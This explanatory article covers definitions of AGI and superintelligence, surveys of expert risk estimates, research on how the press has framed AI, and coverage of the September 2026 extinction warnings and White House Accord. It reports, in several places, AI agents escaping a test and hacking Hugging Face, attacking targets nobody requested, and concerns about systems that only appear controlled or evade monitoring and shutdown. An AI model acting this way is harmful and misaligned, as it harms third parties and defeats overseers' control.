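# Public understanding of advanced AI risk, and how schools can prepare students for much more capable AI

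## What do superintelligence and advanced AI risk mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Advanced AI risk is the harm these systems could do once they match or surpass people at most of this work. People use the phrase for different harms, such as human extinction, terrorism aided by highly capable AI, or mass unemployment, and often do not say which they mean.

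### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the definition, and the competing versions set quite different standards, so two experts can agree on what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties AGI to economic performance but doesn't specify which tasks count. Some expert surveys ask about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other researchers borrow from intelligence testing and score AI on ten mental abilities, including memory and reasoning. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*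 (2026).

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the level of the median person and superintelligence above human ability in virtually every domain, with no sharp line between them. Genewein's Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026) also treats general intelligence as a continuum.

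Journalists often conflate superintelligence and AGI. *Tech Titans Unite to Halt AI Superintelligence Development* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025), an article in the magazine SUCCESS, explained superintelligence as AI "way beyond our best scientists". Three paragraphs later, it described an open letter against AI that could "reach or exceed human-level intelligence", which describes AGI. The letter, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, concerned systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). A reader of the article would think that the signatories wanted to ban something much closer to the present than they did. President Trump has since added to the confusion by proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general (Business Today, *What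 is 'super intelligence'?*).

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the difficulty as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. "Catastrophe" usually means something less severe, but writers differ on how much less.

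### What AI can do in December 2026

Superintelligence does not exist yet, but AI systems now write software, run experiments and work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Their most striking results are in mathematics. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, after as many as 10,000 agents had worked on it together. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann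 Hypothesis*. Within days Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* connects this remark with the proof. Such systems still make basic errors in long projects and state falsehoods, and no AI has yet developed its own successor without people, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. They also do not always stay where their developers put them. CBS News reports that a model OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

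### The argument for catastrophic risk

The argument for advanced AI risk is that AI systems become more capable than people, that their aims are not reliably the ones their developers intended, that they gain power or people give it to them, and that their errors become hard to reverse.

Few people now deny that AI keeps getting more capable, but they disagree about how far it will go and how fast. Those who expect a sudden leap rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, with each round faster than the last. Klainerman, a mathematician, objects that nothing of the kind has happened. Existing systems improve parts of their own machinery, towards goals that people set. Klainerman doubts that such a search could ever have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, because a new theory changes what counts as a good answer.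 Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct, but does not consider a proof a new way of thinking. This is a fair objection to the prediction of a sudden leap. It weakens the overall case for advanced AI risk less, because engineers could also build systems that outdo people at planning, persuasion and computer work through steady effort.

The claim about aims rests on how developers train these systems. They reward outputs that score well rather than writing in the goals line by line, so a system may learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, lists failures that researchers fear: a system pursues a flawed target to an extreme, its goals drift as its surroundings change, or it only appears to be under control.

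Some researchers object that today's language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI could. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard event where the physicist Greg Kestin put that point to Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces an older objection to the Kantian tradition, in which a more rational being understands morality better and is better able to act on it. Both objections depend on the further premise that whoever understands a goal will also adopt it, but a swindler can understand a victim's wishes without adopting them.

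An AI that could only give bad advice would be a limited danger. The danger grows if AI gains power, which it might do by seizing it. People might also hand power over, as when a firm automates its decisions because a rival has done so, or an army fields autonomous weapons because another army has them. The main evidence for scepticism comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have by 2043, the researchers judged "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance. According to Outlook India's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, current systems also cannot evade monitoring, plan far ahead or resist shutdown well enough to escape human control. Both findings concern AI seizing power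 and have little bearing on whether people will hand it over.

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. People who accept the argument doubt this would work with a system more capable than its overseers, because it could hide a fault until it was too late to correct. Others expect smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act. Forecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, hold both views. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event could serve as a warning, but it might come too late. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

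The argument works only if all four claims are true, so modest disagreements about each claim can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. In an invented example, someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the claims before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% for each claim, it is about 6%, and at 30% it is below 1%.

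### Loss of control, misuse and present harms

The argument above is about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Misuse is a different risk, in which the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm. MIT Sloan gives hacking and the design of biological weapons as examples. Better control over AI does not by itself prevent misuse, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a criminal or a would-be dictator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, fears that companies that managed to control superintelligence would put enormous power in the hands of a few people.

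AI can spread false information, invade privacy and eliminate jobs without being superintelligent, and many researchers worry more about these harms than about superintelligence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. This goes slightly beyond what the question can show, because someone who worries most about fraud may still think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance. False information was the top concern in the 2023 survey, where 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

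### How large experts think the risk is

The figure people quote most often comes from the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

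Other researchers in the same survey, chosen at random, saw slightly different wordings of the question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for all causes. A single cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so the answers depend partly on the wording, and the difference between 5% and 10% is not a reliable basis for conclusions.

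Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The survey's lead researcher replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. That is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample. However, 5% may simply be roughly what a busy person writes down for something that sounds unlikely but not absurd.

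Newer surveys mostly ask about disasters smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and their answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, uses a far lower threshold, counting a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The university's announcement of the study, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), reported "at least a 10 per cent" chance of catastrophe within five years.

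| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, same survey | The same, through human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, same survey | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
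| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; for 5 of 24 with pragmatic safeguards |

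Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates do not all refer to the same outcome. The list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he was speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

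Chatbots' answers don't reflect this disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk suspects that these answers are based on published surveys and other human writing. A pupil who asks a chatbot may well be told "about 10%" and assume that experts agree on that figure.

### Why schools have a stake, and what a frame is

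A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2039, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do by then differ enormously. In *Why education systems need to anticipate the AGI revolution*, Fadel argues that lessons about AI are not enough, and that authorities should start working out now what else to teach because they take so long to make and carry out decisions. Parents, teachers and pupils will be watching, and most will have learned about the subject from the news, while few will have read a survey of AI researchers.

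News stories frame an issue by presenting a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. A frame doesn't have to contain anything false. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. An editor could accurately print "Most AI researchers see a real chance of disaster" or "Two in three AI researchers expect more good than harm". Readers of the first headline will want to know who is going to restrain the companies, while readers of the second are more likely to ask when the benefits will arrive.

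## How has the press framed AI over the years?

Researchers study news frames through content analysis, in which people or software label a large number of articles by fixed rules, for example by whether each one is optimistic or pessimistic, or whether it mentions job losses. Their results seem to conflict. Some find that journalists hype AI and repeat what companies tell them, while other critics complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Much of the conflict arises because each group read different newspapers, from different years, and counted different things.

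### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest record of how the press has framed AI covers one newspaper, the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of its articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale. The workers also marked which hopes and fears the paragraph expressed, using a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint.

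In the paper's article summaries from 1956 to 1986, 247 mentioned robots and only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977. In the 1950s a "robot" was often a guided missile. Coverage of AI then fell during the "AI winter" that began in 1987, a slump in interest after the technology failed to do what its promoters had promised. Coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The subject matter followed the technology of the day. "Space weapons" was a typical keyword for AI articles in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and "driverless vehicles" after 2010.

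Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worries about jobs rose sharply in the final years. Hopes for AI in healthcare also rose, while complaints that AI was making too little progress, which had peaked in 1988, became rarer. Coverage can stay optimistic overall while a particular fear spreads, because an article that praises a new medical tool may also quote someone who fears where the research leads.

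The size of that increase is uncertain. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and each counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were not about that topic. The increase itself is more certain, because they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

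### From niche topic to business story

AI was a niche topic in the news until the mid-2010s, according to *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* from CAIS, a German internet research centre. As AI spread into ordinary products, the press covered it in connection with more topics. Software that grouped articles by vocabulary identified 14 frames in 3,098 articles published by the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. These frames included consumer products, finance, healthcare, weapons and rivalry with China. The number of articles about government and regulation rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The tone grew more critical over the decade, and the two newspapers were slightly more negative than the two technology titles.

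More than half of those articles mentioned at least one of four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. Bias came up most often. The software searched only for these four, so the figures don't measure how often the articles discussed loss of control or extinction.

Even so, most studies of this period describe friendly coverage. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 of them and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an article by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. An economic frame treats AI as a matter of products, investment and competition, which encourages readers to ask who will profit more than who is responsible for failures. Researchers in Canada also found that newspapers there covered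 AI more as business than as science and quoted few critics. A comparison of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022 found that each country's press projected its own hopes and fears onto the technology.

For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three trained students read 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal and record 40 features of each. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of them, and the reverse was true in 37%.

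The American quality press appears mildly positive about AI largely because of the Journal, a business newspaper that supplied nearly half of the articles. The Journal stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%. The Times stressed costs slightly more often than benefits (43% against 38%), and the Post did so much more often (50% against 29%). Without the Journal, 46% of the articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits.

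Grand promises were rare in all three newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues found more articles about disappointment with AI, such as a Times piece on the faded ambitions of IBM's Watson, than articles with what they call hype rhetoric. Most articles contained neither. Nine in ten concentrated on the present, and 53% mentioned technical shortcomings. Only five of the 208 mentioned possible mass job losses. About 9% mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, but only a few described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and when it did, it was usually being criticised.

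### Which risks reached the news after ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the number of AI articles rose sharply in 2023. There were too many for researchers to read themselves, so they began using language models to analyze them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list every harm reported in the articles and then sort the harms into categories. Of the articles collected, 16,312 reported at least one harm.

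Societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported a harm. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, existential risk in 7.2%, and environmental risk in 1.9%. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most, at about 9%, and African outlets least.

The percentages are shares of the articles that report a harm. Existential risk accounts for just under 3% of all 42,853 articles. It ranked fifth of six categories, but Allaham and colleagues had started with twelve and dropped the six that GPT-4o recognised poorly. In some of the categories they kept, only about six in ten of the model's labels matched those of human readers. Their software also failed to retrieve most of the articles it looked for, many of which were behind paywalls. These problems could change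 a figure by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to account for the gap between 7% and 51%.

The same team compared six countries over the same period in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles that reported harms, compared with 25.1% of Israeli ones. Australian and British outlets gave more space to misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, than American outlets did.

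They also compared US outlets by political leaning, using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets and ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, an independent website. Right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination or toxic content in 36%, compared with 25%. The two sides reported on different victims of discrimination. Right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots favoured leftist sources and that Google's Gemini drew the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

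That study has no separate category for extinction, which it groups with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Within this category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-leaning outlets focused on mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning ones focused on chatbots with weak safeguards. Existential risk was also more common in right-leaning outlets in the 27-country data, appearing in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles and 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. The difference is small, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so a few editors could have produced much of the pattern.

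### Four narratives

Counting topics does not show how a story connects them. In an October 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors proposed four narratives about generative AI, which produces text and images. The Hertie School, one co-author's university, summarises the article in *Anita Gohdes* (2024).

The existential risk narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with consequences as bad as extinction. Effective accelerationists believe that AI will solve global problems, that its risks are minimal and that developers should move fast. In the immediate risks narrative, present problems such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access come first, and long-term dangers are speculation. The balanced narrative is that rules should address both present and existential risks.

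The choice of frame can change what a story is about. Suppose a company announces a model that finds security holes in software better than any specialist. A journalist concerned with existential risk will ask whether anyone could still stop such a system a few versions later. An accelerationist will write that engineers can now repair hospital computers in days, and that delay would leave patients exposed. A journalist concerned with immediate harms will look for people whose bank accounts criminals could empty this year. A balanced story will probably focus on a regulator who has to consider both the immediate thefts and the risks from later versions.

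Gilardi and colleagues warn that each narrative may serve commercial or political interests, and that a dominant one can distort what governments and researchers focus on. The balanced narrative deserves the same suspicion, even though it sounds neutral, because it assumes that existential risk is serious enough to regulate. Many people who worry about immediate harms deny this.

A much larger collection of texts suggests that the four narratives omit some arguments. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their software mapped words so that those with similar uses were close together, then identified clusters of words as topics. The researchers discussed the topics in 57 interviews with people who work in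 AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

They describe three debates. The first, about method, is whether AI's abilities come from expert knowledge that people write into it or emerge from large amounts of data and computing power. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. Reporters can take a side in this debate without noticing, by writing that a chatbot "decided" or "wanted" something. The third, about morality, is whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and this is where the existential and accelerationist narratives conflict.

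The interviews supplied much of the evidence for these debates, and Anthis and colleagues did not count how many newspaper articles took each side. They found that newspapers focused relatively more on the parts of AI systems, such as smart home devices, while Twitter focused more on social issues, such as European law.

### Company sources, robot pictures and headlines

Part of the framing comes from journalists' working routines. A product launch gives a reporter a date, a spokesperson and something to photograph, whereas a slow change in how banks assess loans offers none of these. In Britain in 2018, nearly 60% of AI articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to Reuters Institute research cited by Nielsen. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

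In the American dailies, an article's tone was closely related to its sources. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI system under discussion, counting university scientists who described their own inventions as having one. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such people. Activists were the most critical sources, but they appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

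The choice of sources does not explain all of that difference, because the topic influences whom a reporter calls. Someone writing about a new product will call its maker, and someone writing about a wrongful arrest will start with the person arrested. Reporters can also question what their sources say. When the New York Times quoted only people with a stake, it still stressed downsides in 38% of the articles, often because the journalist voiced doubts. The figure for the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

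Software has no appearance, so editors must choose something else to illustrate articles about AI. Critics have long objected to humanoid robots and stills from science fiction, which suggest a machine with a body and a will and leave out the people who built it. At least in Germany, editors use such images less often than the critics suppose. Six German newspapers and magazines printed 818 images with their AI articles in 2019 and in the year from November 2022. People made up about 45% of the things pictured in both periods, while robots fell from 16% to 7% and computers rose from 9% to 13%. Nearly all the remaining robots looked human. These were quality titles, and tabloids may choose different images.

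Headlines compress a story more than any other part of it, and at many newspapers an editor writes them, not the reporter. According to early research that Nielsen describes, British headlines about generative AI swung between great promise and imminent danger. Headlines also distort research on press coverage. Vicsek and colleagues point out that after ChatGPT's release, coverage was so extensive that most analysts examined only headlines or fragments of articles. In such a study, an article with an alarming headline and eight paragraphs of qualifications counts as alarming.

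### Hype or panic?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called press coverage of AI "sensationalised crap", and Nielsen heard technologists object to relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" and argues that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and environmental damage. An article on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project presents the panic as part of a recurring cycle in which a new technology causes alarm, the public gets used to it, and the media lose interest without correcting the record. The cycle describes reasonably well what happened with technologies that proved harmless, but nobody can tell from the early alarm alone which new technologies will be harmless.

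Nielsen accepts that some articles are sensational but thinks the bigger problem is that journalists too often take claims about what AI can do at face value. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asks why news organisations hype each new wave of AI without looking up what they printed during the last one.

The measurements behind these complaints differ in three ways: the period, the choice of outlets, and what the percentage is a share of.

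| Study | Articles | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986–May 2016 | Overall attitude of AI articles | 2–3 optimistic for each pessimistic |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, July 2021–June 2022 | Whether benefits or costs dominate | Benefits 46%, costs 37% |
| Gilardi and co-authors | Generative AI news, including the surge of 2023 | Negative tone | 46% negative |
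| Allaham and colleagues | 27 countries, January 2022–October 2024 | Existential risk, among articles reporting a harm | 7.2% |

Much of the disagreement between studies of AI coverage comes from the periods they examine. The studies that find mostly positive coverage largely describe the years before ChatGPT. Gilardi and co-authors found that 46% of the generative AI news they studied was negative and that positive coverage declined. Someone who read about AI mainly in 2015 and someone who started in 2023 could reasonably disagree about how the press covers it.

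The 27-country data can support opposite criticisms of the press, depending on whether a critic cites shares or counts. Roughly 38% of the AI articles reported some harm, so a critic of hype can point out that most reported none. A critic of panic can reply that almost 1,200 articles mentioned existential risk, which is a lot even though it is under 3% of the total. Such counts give a front-page story the same weight as a passing remark on page 20. As the volume of AI news grows, readers also come across more stories about extinction, even if the share stays the same.

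Coverage can also contain both hype and panic, because both assume that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe. Anthis and colleagues argue that a warning such as "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" is easily shortened to "Superintelligence is coming", which attracts investors. They cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, played a critical role in the decision to start the company. They consider this mechanism plausible but have not measured how often it happens.

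The evidence favours Nielsen's view for the years up to 2022, when business stories and company sources were common and extinction was a marginal subject. After that, coverage became markedly more negative, so the charge of uncritical enthusiasm fits it less well, though the charge of panic over extinction still describes only a small part of it. Weiss-Blatt also claims that stories about extinction crowd out concern about present harms, but the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) do not support this.

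All these findings describe press coverage from before the extinction warnings of September 2026. The New York Times series ends in 2016, the four-outlet study in May 2021, and the three-daily study in June 2022. The newspaper articles in *Method, Mind, and Morality* run to June 2024, and those in the two multi-country studies run to October 2024, almost two years before the warnings.

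## How did the press cover the extinction warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. News programmes and politicians discussed the warning for much of the month. The argument was old, and many critics thought reporters covered it badly.

### From a resignation to a White House meeting

The subject was already in the news before the resignation. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme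 caution".

Jacob Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread, including his suggestion of a temporary ban on making models more capable.

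Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a further post, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about a superintelligence that arose from recursive self-improvement.

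Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the thread drew more than 125 million views on X. That figure measures the thread's reach on X, not how many articles newspapers printed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the thread "dominated headlines and cable news", and lists staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who backed it.

Television interviews followed within a day. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026) reports that Coxon, on Fox News on 9 September, compared AI with nuclear weapons, which people at least know how to control. The same evening, the BBC's Newsnight interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon was still giving interviews on 17 September,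 when he appeared in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

He emphasized different things to different interviewers. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN "Right now there's no risk of extinction", and telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Both statements can be true if AI improves very fast, but someone who saw only the CNN interview would have come away with a different idea of the danger than someone who saw only the Journal's.

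On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, and Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators.

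### The Accord and the new official name

President Trump met the heads of the technology companies at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign.

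Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it mentions possible later laws. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The outside audit resembles the first of Amodei's steps, but the point of his essay was to limit the speed of development, and none of the Accord's four layers does that. Amodei signed the Accord and called it "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

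Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Compton's Fox Business article, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), confirm the change. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not require agencies to alter existing regulations or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

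The order changes only the technology's name. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that "SI" covers the same systems that federal law calls artificial intelligence. A week earlier, Trump had complained to the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". In the same month that Coxon and Hubinger used "superintelligence" for a future system that might kill everyone, the White House began using nearly the same word for existing products, including a website that answers questions about government services. A pupil who searches for the word may now find both meanings in the same search results.

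### Four news reports

Reports of the resignation drew on the same few posts but differed in whom else they quoted. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, is a conventional news report. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, presents Coxon as the latest of a series of worried employees and describes the concerns as "not new". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough..."* reports a television interview of 10 September. CBS News also published the explainer on superintelligence that quoted Daniel Kokotajlo on the concentration of power.

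| Report | People quoted | Evidence for the danger | Remedy mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times | Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki | What insiders believe; the summer's hacks | Coordinated slowdown, government intervention, a bill to suspend development |
| CNN, in Scripps News | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman | Earlier warnings and resignations; incidents during tests | Regulation, which seems "far off"; a slower pace |
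| CBS News, interview | Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson | *Terminator*, a light bulb, bioweapons | Only Anthropic's own safeguards and tests |
| CBS News, explainer | Coxon, Hubinger, four outside experts, Sanders | The Hugging Face hack; forecasts | A ban on superintelligence |

Four reports are a tiny sample of the coverage, though two are news agency stories of the kind that many outlets reprint. All four made clear that the fear was about future systems. Three included a statement that current models posed little or no such danger, and the explainer called superintelligence "hypothetical". The reports were therefore more careful than their headlines suggested.

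Two of the reports contain mistakes. Scripps News gave Hubinger's estimate as "under 10%" when he had written that it was more than 10%. This reverses his meaning, because "under 10%" could include almost no risk. The Straits Times dated Pachocki's warning to 13 September in an article published on the 9th. Its headline also put "playing with our lives" in quotation marks, although the word in Coxon's thread was "gambling".

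### Who counts as an expert?

The science writer Philip Ball objected to how much authority the coverage gave people in the industry. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that interviewers asked them so little. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number, which Ball thought he had "plucked out of thin air".

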